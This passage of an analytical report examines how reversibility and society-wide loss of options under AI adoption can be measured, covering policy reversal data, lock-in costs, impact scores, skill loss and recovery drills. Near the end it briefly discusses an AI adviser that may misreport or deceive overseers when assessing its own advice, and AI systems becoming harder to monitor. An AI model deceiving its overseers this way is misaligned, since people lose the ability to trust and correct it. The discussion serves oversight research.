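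Gill and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the towns tried again after a defeat and that more than a quarter later passed a measure. This fits the state referendums, where most of the narrowly defeated proposals that came back did so early. It also shows that a decision's measured reversibility can depend heavily on who wants to reverse it. Land conservation has committed advocates, and putting a question on a town's ballot again is fairly easy.

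A later yes vote didn't fully undo the effects of an earlier no. On average, towns that first voted no never caught up with the conservation funding of towns that had voted yes. Some of the land may also have gone to developers before a later vote could protect it.

The state data also suggest that people overturn rejections more often than adoptions. After a century, nearly 40% of the narrowly rejected policies were in force, while only slightly more than 20% of the narrowly accepted ones were not. Rejecting a proposal therefore seems to leave a government freer to change course than adopting it, though most decisions of both kinds still held.

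### Partial retreats from reform

Governments often reverse a policy only partly, which a yes-or-no measure of whether the policy is in force can miss. *Reform Redux* (Campos and Horváth, 2009) measured how far 25 countries in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union had freed prices and wages, opened to foreign trade and privatised state companies between 1989 and 2001. It counted a reversal in any year when one of these measures fell.

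Such research usually relied on scores from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD). An earlier study using those scores found reversals in about 9% of cases and in only half of the countries. In a VoxEU column, Campos and Horváth reported that every country had reversals, which occurred in 14.2% of cases for prices and wages, 18.1% for privatisation and 20.3% for foreign trade.

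Much of this difference probably comes from how the scores were made. The EBRD's specialists agreed on a mark for each country after looking at its data, whereas Campos and Horváth built their measures directly from recorded data. Campos and Horváth complained that nobody outside the bank could tell exactly which data went into a mark or how the specialists combined them, and that marks sometimes changed when the data had not. They also suspected that governments described everything they had ever done instead of their current efforts, and that international organisations came under pressure not to lower a score. Specialists can, however, discount figures that a government has manipulated. But an index of reversibility that relied on expert marks might well make reforms look smoother and more permanent than they were.

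The causes of reversal matter even more for anyone hoping to build a general index. Campos and Horvath (2012), in *On the reversibility of structural reforms*, found a different main cause for each type of reform:

- Strikes made governments more likely to reverse the freeing of prices.
- Foreign investment made them less likely to reverse privatisation.
- A fall in export prices relative to import prices made them more likely to restore barriers to trade.

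Inflation, financial crises, election timing and changes in government ideology had no systematic effect on any of the three. But US presidents were about 4.5 percentage points more likely to revoke an order in the next term if the White House had changed party. An index with one set of weights would therefore be wrong for at least some reforms, even within the same countries and the same decade.

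### What it costs to go back

For buildings and machines, cost is often the best measure of reversibility. *Assessing carbon lock-in* (Erickson et al., 2015) stud ​ied the tendency of equipment that burns fossil fuels to stay in use and keep out cleaner alternatives. This is a narrower meaning of "lock-in" than a lasting loss of likely futures. The paper assessed major types of equipment in power generation, buildings, industry and transport by how long they last, how much they will emit beyond what climate targets allow, and the carbon price at which replacing them early would make financial sense.

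Suppose electricity from a new coal plant would cost $70 per megawatt-hour, with $40 going to construction and $30 to fuel and staff, while electricity from a new wind farm would cost $50. Wind is cheaper before the coal plant is built. Once it is built, the construction money is already spent, so the owner can undercut wind by $20. The carbon price needed to make closing the plant early worthwhile is a measure of how hard the decision has become to reverse. If coal emits about one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, that price is about $20 per tonne.

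Erickson and colleagues found that carbon lock-in worldwide was greatest for coal plants, gas plants and oil-fuelled vehicles. Their method has the advantage of using units people can check, but it relies on assumptions about future fuel prices and climate targets. Political obstacles are also hard to express as a carbon price. For example, coal miners who expect to lose their jobs may block a closure that would save money.

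Engineers who bury nuclear waste use a simpler approach. In 2011, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency published a retrievability scale that describes how hard it would be to get the waste back at each stage of disposal. The stages are roughly as follows:

| Stage | Where the waste is | How people could get it back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | In a store | Take it out, as the design intends |
| 2 | In an underground disposal cell | Reverse the steps that put it there |
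| 3 | In a sealed cell | Prepare the site and break the seal |
| 4 | In a sealed section of the repository | Dig out the tunnels again |
| 5 | In a closed repository | Dig a new way in from the surface |
| 6 | In the distant future, in decayed containers | Mine it |

Retrieval becomes harder and more expensive at each stage, but the waste also becomes safer to leave unattended. The scale therefore doesn't treat reversibility as something to maximise. The agency also distinguishes retrieving the waste from reversing the decisions that put it there, since a government could reverse its decision on a repository long before anyone moved a container.

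This is the most practical of these tools because anybody can find out which stage a repository has reached. It works for waste because there is one physical object and engineers go through the stages one at a time in a fixed order. The stage numbers give only that order, so going from stage 4 to 5 isn't necessarily as large a loss as going from 1 to 2. Most social policies have no such order. A court reform, for example, may use up money, skills and public trust at different speeds.

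### Reversibility scores for AI

Canada has the best-established official score for AI that takes reversibility into account. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts government systems into four levels. Effects at Level I are "reversible and brief", and those at Level IV are "irreversible and perpetual". The levels also describe how serious the effects are, so it is unclear how to classify a trivial effect that lasts forever or a grave one that officials can quickly correct.

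Officials find a system's level by completing the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and a maximum score of 169. The reversibility of the decision is one of many topics in a section on impact worth up to 52 points. An earlier description of the tool distinguished the levels only by reversibility and duration. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the designers have repeatedly revised the criteria, and that users have included the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the transport and veterans' departments. This shows that governments can use such a questionnaire, but not that its levels predict which systems do lasting damage.

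The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. This instruction is particularly unsuitable for measuring reversibility, because a department that has never investigated whether it could undo a system's effects may get a better result than one that has found it can't.

Several proposals from 2026 give reversibility a more central place, but have had very little testing. Duseja (2026), in *Beyond Remediation*, proposes a threshold called the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline. A harm crosses it if three things are true:

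- Nobody can restore what the harm affected to a state that works as well as before.
- The harm changes trust, credibility or institutional standing across many decisions.
- It spreads through networks faster than a central authority can correct it.

Beyond this threshold, governments should rely on prevention instead of fines and repairs. For harms that are irreversible but localised, Duseja recommends strict liability, under which whoever caused the harm pays even if they were not careless. Duseja leaves mass job losses from automation to economic policy, because they result from systems working as intended.

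Because all three conditions must hold, a low score on one can't disappear into an average. But it also means a slow, permanent loss doesn't cross the threshold. If a country's lawyers gradually forgot how to draft their own rulings, nobody could quickly restore the skill, and trust in the courts might suffer, but the loss wouldn't outpace a central authority trying to correct it. Duseja developed the baseline by comparing existing regulations and drawing on earlier research. It comes with a scoring guide, but no published trial shows that different assessors classify the same harm the same way, or that the harms they label irreversible stay that way.

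The Symmetrian Index, another proposal from 2026, scores AI systems on transparency, reversibility, comprehensibility, plurality and proportionality. Its creator applied it to just over 100 responses each from GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, both now superseded. The models scored nearly 5 out of 5 for comprehensibility but only about 2.4 for reversibility. One person did most of the scoring, and the creator describes the result as a proof of concept. The index rates what a model writes, for example whether an answer reveals how the model reached it, and not whether a policy can be undone. An AI system could fully explain a decision to close a hospital even if the closure would be hard to reverse.

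*In the AI Race, the Best Brakes Win* (Ivey Business School, 2026) presents Ivey professor Hubert Pun's score for company boards. Pun measures reversibility by the time it takes to return a system to a safe state after someone identifies a problem. This gives boards a number they can check, but it leaves out the time before the problem is identified. If an error goes unnoticed for five years and then takes a day to fix, the recovery time is one day. The evidence on fading attention suggests that for public policy, the delay before anyone notices or cares will often be longer than the recovery itself. Ivey Business School also reports no test of whether projects with better scores recover better from failures.

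### How a good total hides a fatal weakness

According to Ivey Business School's *Governance Readiness Diagnostic*, a project's score is

R + S + (1 − C).

R is reversibility, S is stewardship (how clearly a capable person is responsible for the system) and C is criticality (how much damage a failure could do). Each runs from 0 to 1. A total below 1 puts the project in the Red zone, where work should pause. Projects scoring 1.0 to 1.9 are Yellow and need more safeguards before wider use.

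A project whose failures nobody could reverse (R = 0) and which could do the greatest possible damage (C = 1) is rated Yellow if it has an excellent manager (S = 1), because its total is 0 + 1 + (1 − 1) = 1.0. If the manager rates only 0.9, the project is Red. A separate rule makes any project Red if reversibility and stewardship are both 0.4 or less, but it doesn't apply here because stewardship is high. Ivey Business School does require a reversibility of at least 0.6 for the Green zone, which prevents the worst rating mistakes in that zone.

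The Canadian score has the same weakness. Suppose a system gets all 52 points for impact, so its effects are as severe and irreversible as the questionnaire can record, but no points in the other sections. Its score is 52/169, or 31%, which places it in Level II ("moderate impact"). A real system would probably get some points elsewhere, but it would need at least 76% to reach Level IV, whose effects are supposed to be irreversible and perpetual.

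When a score is the average of equally weighted answers, adding questions makes it less sensitive to the one answer that might matter most. If each of n answers is between 0 and 1, a single answer can change the score by at most 1/n. Total irreversibility in one respect therefore lowers the score by at most 0.2 with five answers, and by less than 0.02 with 65.

Other ways of combining the answers have problems too. Three hypothetical reforms can illustrate this, each scored from 0 (impossible to reverse) to 1 (easy to reverse) on five components. Reform A replaces the offices that register land ownership and destroys the only copy of their records. Parliament could easily repeal it and reopen the offices, with plenty of public support, but nobody could recover the records. Reform B is moderately easy to reverse in every respect. Reform C also destroys the records and is hard to reverse in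 every other respect.

| Reform | Legal route | Cost | Time | Remaining capacity | Political will | Average | Product | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The average ranks A as the most reversible, even though people can fully undo B but not A. Multiplying the components or taking the lowest one corrects this, but then A and C get the same score, although it would be much easier to recover most of what A changed than most of what C changed. The unreachability penalty had the same weakness.

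An average makes sense if success on one component can make up for failure on another. A government can often spend more money to finish sooner, so it might be reasonable to average cost and time. But no amount of money can replace a record whose only copy is lost. Multiplication makes more sense if every component is necessary. If each number were an independent probability, the product would be the chance of a successful reversal. The components are rarely independent, though, because a government that badly wants to undo a reform is more likely to find the money and change the law.

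### Five separate measures

The evidence gives more support to a profile of five measures, which officials should report side by side and in their own units. For the merged courts, a year after the reform, the profile might look like this:

| Measure | What to record | The merged courts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal route | Who would have to approve a reversal, and by what majority | Parliament, by a simple majority |
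| Cost | The price of restoring the old arrangement or something that works as well, now and in later years | 300 million now, rising by 50 million a year |
| Time | The delay before people notice a fault, and the delay before a replacement works | Perhaps four years to notice, then two to rebuild |
| Lost capacity | Skills, records, organisations and objects that no longer exist or are disappearing | A third of the judges have retired, and no new ones are in training |
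| Political will | Who would campaign for a reversal, who would resist it, and how much attention the issue still gets | Small bar associations in favour, the software supplier against, and almost no press coverage |

The rows after the first show that the country is losing its ability to undo the reform and that few people are likely to object in time. An official who saw only the first row would call the reform easy to undo. The later rows also suggest that training some new judges would protect the country's ability to undo the reform, while making the legal route easier would achieve almost nothing.

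The legal route is the easiest measure to check, but the executive orders and the study of constitutions show that it may reveal little by itself. Estimates of cost and time should each be dated, because both can rise while the law stays the same. Officials should estimate lost capacity as if the AI system were unavailable, since people may want to reverse a reform because they no longer trust the system. They could check the estimate by practising a reversal on a small scale.

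Political will is the hardest to measure and may often matter most. Opinion polls are not enough, because the close referendums suggest that a policy can survive long after voters have stopped wanting it. Better signs might be the number of organisations with staff working on the issue, how often legislators raise it, and how much money either side would gain from a reversal. Most laws stay in force if legislators ignore them, but some expire unless renewed, so the profile should also state what will happen if nobody acts.

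Officials who don't know an entry should write "unknown". The Canadian instructions require them to choose the most favourable answer instead. When officials compare policies, the profile won't always produce a ranking. If one reform would be cheap but slow to undo and another quick but expensive, the choice depends on how urgently people might need to go back. But if one reform is at least as easy to reverse as the other on every measure, it will rank at least as high whatever weights are used.

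Nobody appears to have tested this profile as a whole either. The records Freitas-Groff collected would be a good place to start. Researchers could give assessors the text of old state policies, along with newspapers from the time, and ask them to fill in the five entries without knowing what happened next. They could then check whether the profiles predicted later reversals better than a single score did.

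## Can a whole society's loss of options be measured while it happens?

Officials could complete a profile for every reform and still miss a loss that the reforms cause only in combination. Merging the courts, automating the schools and letting software assess taxes might each look fairly easy to undo, yet together they could leave too few experienced civil servants to undo any of them. Somebody has to watch the society as a whole to notice such a loss early enough to respond.

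### A direction in the statistics

Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026) used a method from physics to look for a direction in social change. In *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, they asked whether the steps in a society's history are more probable in the order they happened than in reverse, a property they call dynamical irreversibility.

The team began by reducing each of 148 countries to three numbers a year, for democracy, economic inequality and GDP per person. The democracy number combines five indices from V-Dem, a project in which experts rate political institutions, and the inequality number combines measures of income and wealth. The data run from 1992 to 2022. The team then assumed that a country's position, x, changes according to

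dx = F(x) dt + √(2D(x)) dW.

F, the drift, is the average speed and direction of change for countries in that position. D, the diffusion, sets how widely individual countries scatter around the average, and dW is random noise. Neural networks estimated F and D from the pooled yearly changes of all the countries, so two countries with the same three numbers have the same prospects in the model, whatever their histories.

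For any path a country has taken, the statistic is

Σ = ln (probability of the observed path / probability of the same path in reverse).

The measure is a sum of yearly contributions. With one variable, constant drift F and constant diffusion D, each year contributes F × Δx / D, where Δx is that year's change. Suppose countries in a certain position gain an average of 1 point on a democracy score each year, so F is 1, and D is 2. A country that gains 3 points contributes 1.5, so the gain is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable as the reverse step. A country that loses 3 points contributes −1.5, and one whose score doesn't change contributes 0.

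The average rate was positive in all eight world regions. Across all countries, the yearly average weakened around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and turned negative in 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, most sharply in countries with high inequality. It then became positive again.

Bae and colleagues also applied the method to Seshat, a database of historical societies. They followed 25 regions, each roughly 100 kilometres across, from 3800 BCE to 1800 CE, using one number for the size of societies and another for their capacity to process information, for example through writing, money and officials. The averages for regions with enough data tended to be positive, but several were near or below zero. In Latium, in central Italy, large positive and negative movements nearly cancelled out.

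The positive averages are less informative than they look. In the one-variable example, F is the average of Δx, so the average contribution is F²/D, which can't be negative. The real model is more complicated, but its regional averages still mostly reflect countries moving the way countries in their position usually do. When the team simulated every country from its starting position under the shared rules, the regions ranked in much the same order as in the real data (rank correlation 0.71).

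None of this shows whether anybody could undo the changes. Reachability depends on what people could do if they tried, whereas dynamical irreversibility depends on what societies usually do. Ordinary economic growth can make a positive contribution even if a recession could wipe it out next year. If a president permanently abolishes elections in a country drifting towards democracy, the contribution is negative, because the step goes against the usual direction. Once the new regime settles and the three numbers stop changing, each further year contributes 0, even if the dictatorship lasts a century. Similarly, the negative turn in 2020 doesn't mean that countries regained lost options.

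Another use of the fitted model comes closer to measuring open futures. The team simulated 1,000 paths for the United States from its position in 1992, and by 2022 the paths had spread across a wide range of levels of democracy and inequality. Researchers could repeat this from each country's latest position and see whether the spread shrinks over time. This would estimate how many futures remain likely, as the definition of lock-in requires. But the estimate would be based on how countries behaved between 1992 and 2022, when no ruler had an army of loyal AI systems.

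### Steps that look normal

The same model can flag unusual events. Bae and colleagues calculate the probability that an ordinary year would bring a change at least as surprising as the observed one, and convert it to a score. A score of 2 means a probability of 1 in 100, and 3 means 1 in 1,000. South Korea had a high score in 1998, after the Asian financial crisis and the country's first transfer of presidential power to the opposition, and the United States had one in 2017, when its democracy number fell.

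Two further scores use the next observation to show whether the departure lasted. For example, China's shift towards higher inequality in 2010 persisted, while a disruption in Latium around 600 CE had largely disappeared by the next observation. An overseer would want this information but has to wait for the next observation to get it.

By construction, a score of 2 or more also flags 1% of ordinary changes. With 148 countries, that is about one and a half false alarms a year. If a serious loss of options began in one of every 500 country-years, and the score flagged 80% of these cases, only about one alarm in seven would be real.

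The greater weakness is that these short-term tests miss departures that build up through steps that are each plausible on their own, as the team acknowledges. Many people expect AI to erode human influence in this way. Suppose a country's democracy number normally moves up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 1 point a year, and one country loses half a point every year. A change of at least that size happens in 62% of ordinary years, so each year's loss scores only 0.2 and nobody investigates. After 30 years the country has lost 15 points, which would happen by chance about six times in 1,000. An analyst who tested the running total from the beginning would reach the 1-in-100 threshold only in the 27th year.

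Even that test could fail if AI pushed most countries in the same direction at once. Researchers who refitted the model to the new data would find that the drift had changed, and each country's losses would look typical.

The team found a similar pattern in how often 364 English words appeared in books between 1850 and 2019, this time letting the normal pattern of change vary over time. For words associated with emotion, the rate of dynamical irreversibility rose from 0.28 a year in 1900–1960 to 0.69 in 1990–2016, while the average score for unusual changes stayed close to what chance would produce. The use of these words was changing in a more definite direction, but through steps that looked ordinary for their time.

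### Fewer beliefs in circulation

A society can also lose options because people stop considering them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines one way chatbots might cause this. Developers train AI systems on what people write, people adopt some of what the systems tell them, and developers then train the next systems on what those people write. Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" to mean that one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade, which is narrower than a lasting loss of likely futures.

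In one model, an AI system and a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements, and the AI reports a combination of everyone's current beliefs. People treat this report as independent evidence even though it already includes their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

The weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence is λ₁, and the weight that each person gives to the AI's is λ₂. One trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, and the threshold is

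(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

Below 1, old opinions fade and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. Above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount each round. The group becomes increasingly certain of an answer that depends on its early errors, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will almost surely never reach the right one.

With 100 people, both weights only have to exceed 0.1. With a million, they only have to exceed 0.001, so a popular chatbot could easily pass the threshold for lock-in if λ₁ stayed the same as more people joined. But if the AI averages people's confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the threshold becomes λ₂ = 1, however many people there are. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI's view more than their own. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to discount opinions more as a group grows.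 An overseer can't use the threshold as an alarm without estimates of both weights, which are much harder to observe than the number of users.

The team also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, which argued about four topics taken from Reddit. Another copy acted as an expert but got its opinions from the group. In every run, the group converged on a view near one end of the scale. The simulation shows that the loop can work in ordinary language. It shows little about how people would behave, because the team instructed the copies to consult the expert and told them how much to trust it.

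The evidence on real people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over about a year with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, both long superseded. The researchers extracted more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas on the smallest branches. To measure diversity, they drew pairs of concepts at random and found the smallest branch that contained both. The measure is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. Their main analysis used only concepts about morality, politics or religion.

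On this measure, the diversity of what users wrote fell over time for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5-turbo. Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the trend bent downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as it should if training on recent human data feeds the loop. It did at all three switches with available data. Among the most active 1% of users, all six versions of the analysis pointed towards lower diversity after a switch, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence from the switches early-stage. Messages to a chatbot are also a poor record of what people believe, since users may simply have started using the site for different tasks.

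Even a perfect measure of diversity would raise false alarms, because people's beliefs also converge when they learn something. Most people now agree that the Earth goes round the Sun, and this is no loss. Lock-in differs from learning because people would keep their beliefs despite good evidence against them. Researchers could test for this by showing a random sample of people new evidence every year and recording how many change their minds. If diversity and people's willingness to change their minds were both falling, the case for concern would be much stronger.

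### Skill without AI

People can disagree about everything and still become unable to manage without AI. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that delegating to AI can make sense for each individual and yet leave everybody worse off. The skill-loss model in *The enrichment paradox* puts numbers on a process of this kind. Its main equation is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

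H is human skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate. The first term is learning and the second is forgetting. The constants α and β set their speeds, and ε, usually 0.01, is a small capacity to relearn from nothing. In a second equation, delegation grows when the AI's capability, K, exceeds H, and when other people are delegating.

The team simulated 100 people at different values of K, where 1 stands for full human competence. Average skill stayed above 0.8 when K was below 0.8, but ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85 and at 0.16 when K was 0.9. The decline was steepest at about 0.85, which the paper calls the critical threshold. The threshold ranged from roughly 0.82 to 0.92 under other assumptions. This steep decline is purely a product of the model, and the paper describes it as a hypothesis that long-term studies have yet to test.

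Even if the threshold is real, it would be of little use as a warning now. The paper estimates K by dividing AI scores on four professional tests by those of human experts. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in 2025. The paper treats these figures as upper bounds because tests can overstate competence at real work. Taken at face value, they put K above the threshold since 2023. Officials would learn more by measuring H, which is how well people do the work when the AI is off.

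The paper gives inconsistent estimates of how long recovery would take. The main text refers to centuries, and a supplement gives about 2,000 time units to go from no skill to half of full skill after people stop using AI. A separate analysis gives 78 units. Solving the equation with the supplement's own values (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01) gives about 92. The 2,000 figure appears to be based on relearning staying as slow as it is at the start, but in the model relearning speeds up as skill returns. If a unit is a year, 92 units is still longer than most careers, but much less alarming than 2,000. Starting with a tenth of full skill instead of none cuts the time to about 42 units, so keeping even a few competent people would make recovery much faster.

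In the model, with K at 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raises their eventual skill from 0.16 to 0.31. The paper correctly describes this as preserving 92% more capability, but 0.31 is still well below 0.5, its threshold for resilience. Only the strictest rule tested, 40% of tasks, passed that threshold, narrowly, at 0.53. Random AI failures also help because they make people work without AI, so in the model a perfectly reliable AI system is the worst one for human skill.

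The evidence behind these claims is more modest. The paper cites Bastani and colleagues, who found that students given unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than a control group on exams taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers caused no such decline. In a study by Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors became 21% less likely to find precancerous growths in unassisted colonoscopies after 12 weeks of working with AI.

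These findings show that people can lose skill quickly, at least in some tasks, but they barely test the model, because the paper set the forgetting rate separately for each case to match a single observed decline. The paper also fitted the model very closely to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, but it used internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, and the scores predate the wide use of chatbots.

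### How much uncertainty an event removes

National statistics, chat logs and skill tests all describe the present. The variance in the value of the future is a forward-looking measure. It is the average squared distance between how well things might go and how well they are expected to go. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects this variance to fall by one-third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. He offers the figure as his own judgement and shows no calculation.

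Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. Its expected value is 50, and its variance is 50² = 2,500 because either outcome is 50 away from the average. Then an event, perhaps the founding of a world government, makes one of the two outcomes 90% likely. The variance falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 100² = 900, a drop of 64%. A shift from even odds to about 79 to 21 would reduce the variance by a third.

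The variance is 900 whether the good future or the bad one has become 90% likely. Anyone who uses the measure therefore has to report the expected value too, which is 90 in the first case and 10 in the second. A disaster can even raise the variance. If a society with a 90% chance of the good future suffers a coup that cuts its chances to 50%, the variance climbs from 900 back to 2,500, and an overseer who looked only at the variance would conclude that the coup had given the society more options.

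Variance can also disappear without anyone losing a choice. If people became wise enough to be sure of picking the best of ten open futures, the value of the outcome would no longer be uncertain, even though they could still choose any of the ten. Option value depends on whether the uncertainty disappears because people can choose well or because they can no longer choose.

Measuring this variance would mean asking forecasters to put odds and values on futures that may be centuries away. The results would come too late to show which forecasters were good at it, and forecasters with different values would give different numbers even if they agreed on the odds. It would be more practical to ask about concrete events, such as whether a country's governing party will lose an election and leave office in the next 20 years. Forecasters could build a track record on two-year versions of that question.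 A sudden shift towards certainty that a government will never lose power would then be a useful warning, although it would cover only a small part of what makes the future valuable.

### Comparing the signals

| Signal | Data needed | Warning time | Main source of false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamical irreversibility | Decades of national statistics for many countries | None for practical irreversibility, because it describes past change | Ordinary growth and development |
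| Unusual-change score | The same | About a year for a sudden break, decades or never for a slow decline | Chance, at a rate of 1% per country per year for a score of 2 |
| Diversity of beliefs | Large samples of chat logs or surveys | Possibly months | People learning the truth, or using chatbots for different tasks |
| Skill without AI | Regular tests with the AI switched off | Weeks to years, depending on the skill | Skills that nobody needs any more |
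| Variance in the future's value | Forecasts and agreed values | Potentially the longest, because it looks ahead | Forecasters learning something or changing their minds |

There may be little time to warn of a loss of options. In MacAskill's scenario of lock-in escape velocity, leaders start with only ten years of secure power. In the earlier example of slow decline, a test of the running total took 27 years to detect the decline. National statistics are therefore better suited to studying the loss of options afterwards than to preventing it.

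How well people can work without AI is the most promising signal to start with. Officials can measure it directly, without a model of the whole society, and the tests give people practice. To limit false alarms, officials could test only the skills needed to run a service without its AI system or to replace that system, such as drafting a ruling, and leave out skills people are happy to lose, such as long division. But a country could have excellent judges and still be a dictatorship, so skill tests need to run alongside measures of who holds power and whether voters can remove them.

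A society that tracks several signals must decide how many should give an alarm before it acts. Suppose two signals each give a false alarm in 10% of years, independently. Acting on either means responding to a false alarm in 19% of years. Waiting for both cuts this to 1%, but delays the response until the slower signal gives its alarm. Acting on one is sensible when the response causes little disruption, such as an inquiry or an extra day of AI-free practice each month. Shutting down a system that runs hospitals is disruptive enough to justify waiting for both, unless the delay could make the loss permanent.

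Access to data may be a bigger obstacle than choosing a threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that AI companies are best placed to find out whether chatbots reduce the diversity of beliefs, because they could run randomised experiments on their own users and follow them for years. But the companies would be studying whether their own products cause harm.

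## Can anyone check a claim that options have been kept open?

AI companies, government departments and AI systems may have reasons to report that people can still change course. No record of events can directly confirm a claim like "We could go back to human judges", because it is about something that hasn't happened and may never happen. But a failed attempt to go back would refute it.

A claim that options have been kept open can be checked only if it is specific enough to be shown false. Waghmare and Sufi argue that such a claim should identify what changed, who has the authority to change it back, what information they saved, what they would do with it, and under what conditions that would work. "The government could reverse the merger of the courts" includes almost none of these details. A more checkable version is "The ministry could reopen 40 courts within six months, without new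 legislation, using the retired judges on its reserve list", which includes most of them and which an auditor could start checking by phoning the judges.

Even a specific claim may hold only under the conditions somebody has tested. Waghmare and Sufi tested a documented way to undo a saved change in Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files. It normally restored everything they measured, but when the change came in the middle of merging two versions, it restored the files and lost the markers of the unfinished merge. They also closed and reopened browser tabs containing unsaved text. Chromium and Firefox recovered text from a plain text box but Safari did not, and none of the three recovered text from a more elaborate editor. These results suggest that designers know a task's reversibility ratio only for the situations they have tested, whereas Zhai and colleagues hold that designers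 know it before the task begins.

### Reversal drills

The most direct check is a drill, in which people carry out all or part of a reversal before they need it. Companies run such drills by switching their computing to a backup site. Veeam's *Most Organizations are Failing Their BC/DR Tests in 2024* (2024) describes a survey in which only 58% of servers came back within the agreed time in organisations' last large-scale recovery test. Veeam sells backup software, so it has an interest in reporting poor results, but the figure suggests that fallbacks often work less well than planned.

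Many organisations don't try out their fallback options. Disaster Recovery Journal's *The State of Disaster Recovery Preparedness 2026* (2026) reports that 40% of 33 decision-makers ran real work from a backup site at least once a year. Fewer than 40% of respondents felt very prepared for a disaster. The sample was small, and the general picture may be worse because many respondents knew more about the subject than average. Many organisations tested one component at a time, which doesn't reproduce a failure that hits a whole site at once. According to IBM, companies typically test a few critical servers and leave the other 95% untested. When a drill fails, they often discover that a critical program depended on a server nobody had thought important.

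Bank regulation provides a longer record. The largest US banks have to write "living wills", which are plans for an orderly bankruptcy. In 2022, regulators found shortcomings in only one of eight plans, Citigroup's, according to ICBA (2022), a trade association of smaller banks. The Federal Reserve (2022) said that the next review would include more testing of what the banks could do. That review found weaknesses in four of the eight plans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024). American Banker's *Fed, FDIC ding four of the largest U.S. banks' unwinding plans* reports that one of the four banks, Citigroup, had such unreliable data that it miscalculated the capital and cash it would need. The extra testing may explain why regulators found more faults, though the announcements don't establish this.

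The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) reports no shortcomings in the eight banks' 2025 plans and says that the banks had fixed the weaknesses found in their 2023 plans. Approval of a plan is still weaker evidence than a bankruptcy that went as planned. Regulators can also disagree about the same evidence. In 2024, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation judged that Citigroup's plan was not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy, while the Federal Reserve's board considered the weakness less serious. Under the agencies' rules, the less serious finding applied. When auditors assess changes that may be permanent, it would be safer to apply the more serious finding.

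A drill also has to test the right skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, by Casner, Geven and colleagues, examines how prolonged use of automation affects pilots. Werfelman (2015) explains in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots had become worse at some mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, but other flying skills had stayed fairly intact. A drill that tested only how they handled the controls could have missed this decline.

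Whether people can take over from an automated system also depends on the conditions they have trained for. Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009 shortly after its automatic flight system handed control to the crew. Investigators listed the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude as a contributing cause, according to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*. Aviation guidelines now recommend regular manual practice, and *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes that surgeons who use AI also practise without it and take periodic tests.

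Small drills can easily miss a gradual decline. HMP Global Learning Network reported that in the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in doctors' unassisted detection rate ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If a study across several medical centres left that much uncertainty, a department that drills a dozen caseworkers once a year has little chance of measuring a similar decline.

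A country can rehearse some reversals, such as drafting court rulings without AI, but not others, such as removing a ruler who refuses to leave. Drills also test whether people can reverse a change when told to, so they give little evidence about whether the people in power would ever order a real reversal.

### Recomputing with another model

Where nobody can run a drill, officials have to rely on a model of what would happen if people tried to go back. If the AI adviser supplies that model, it is assessing its own advice. Its estimates could be wrong without any deceit. It might, for instance, overestimate how quickly people relearn a skill. Overseers also can't assume they would notice deceit. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

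The best available check is to recompute the answer using an independent model and records the adviser didn't write. Kang and colleagues built a safety gate that does a modest version of this. Before each action, the gate rebuilds the state of the simulated business from the database and the log of completed actions, ignoring the agent's own representation of it. It also excludes provisional undo steps drafted by a language model. Kang and colleagues still describe the undo path it finds as a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will succeed.

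A second AI system provides less independence than it seems to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If n forecasters make errors of similar size with a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

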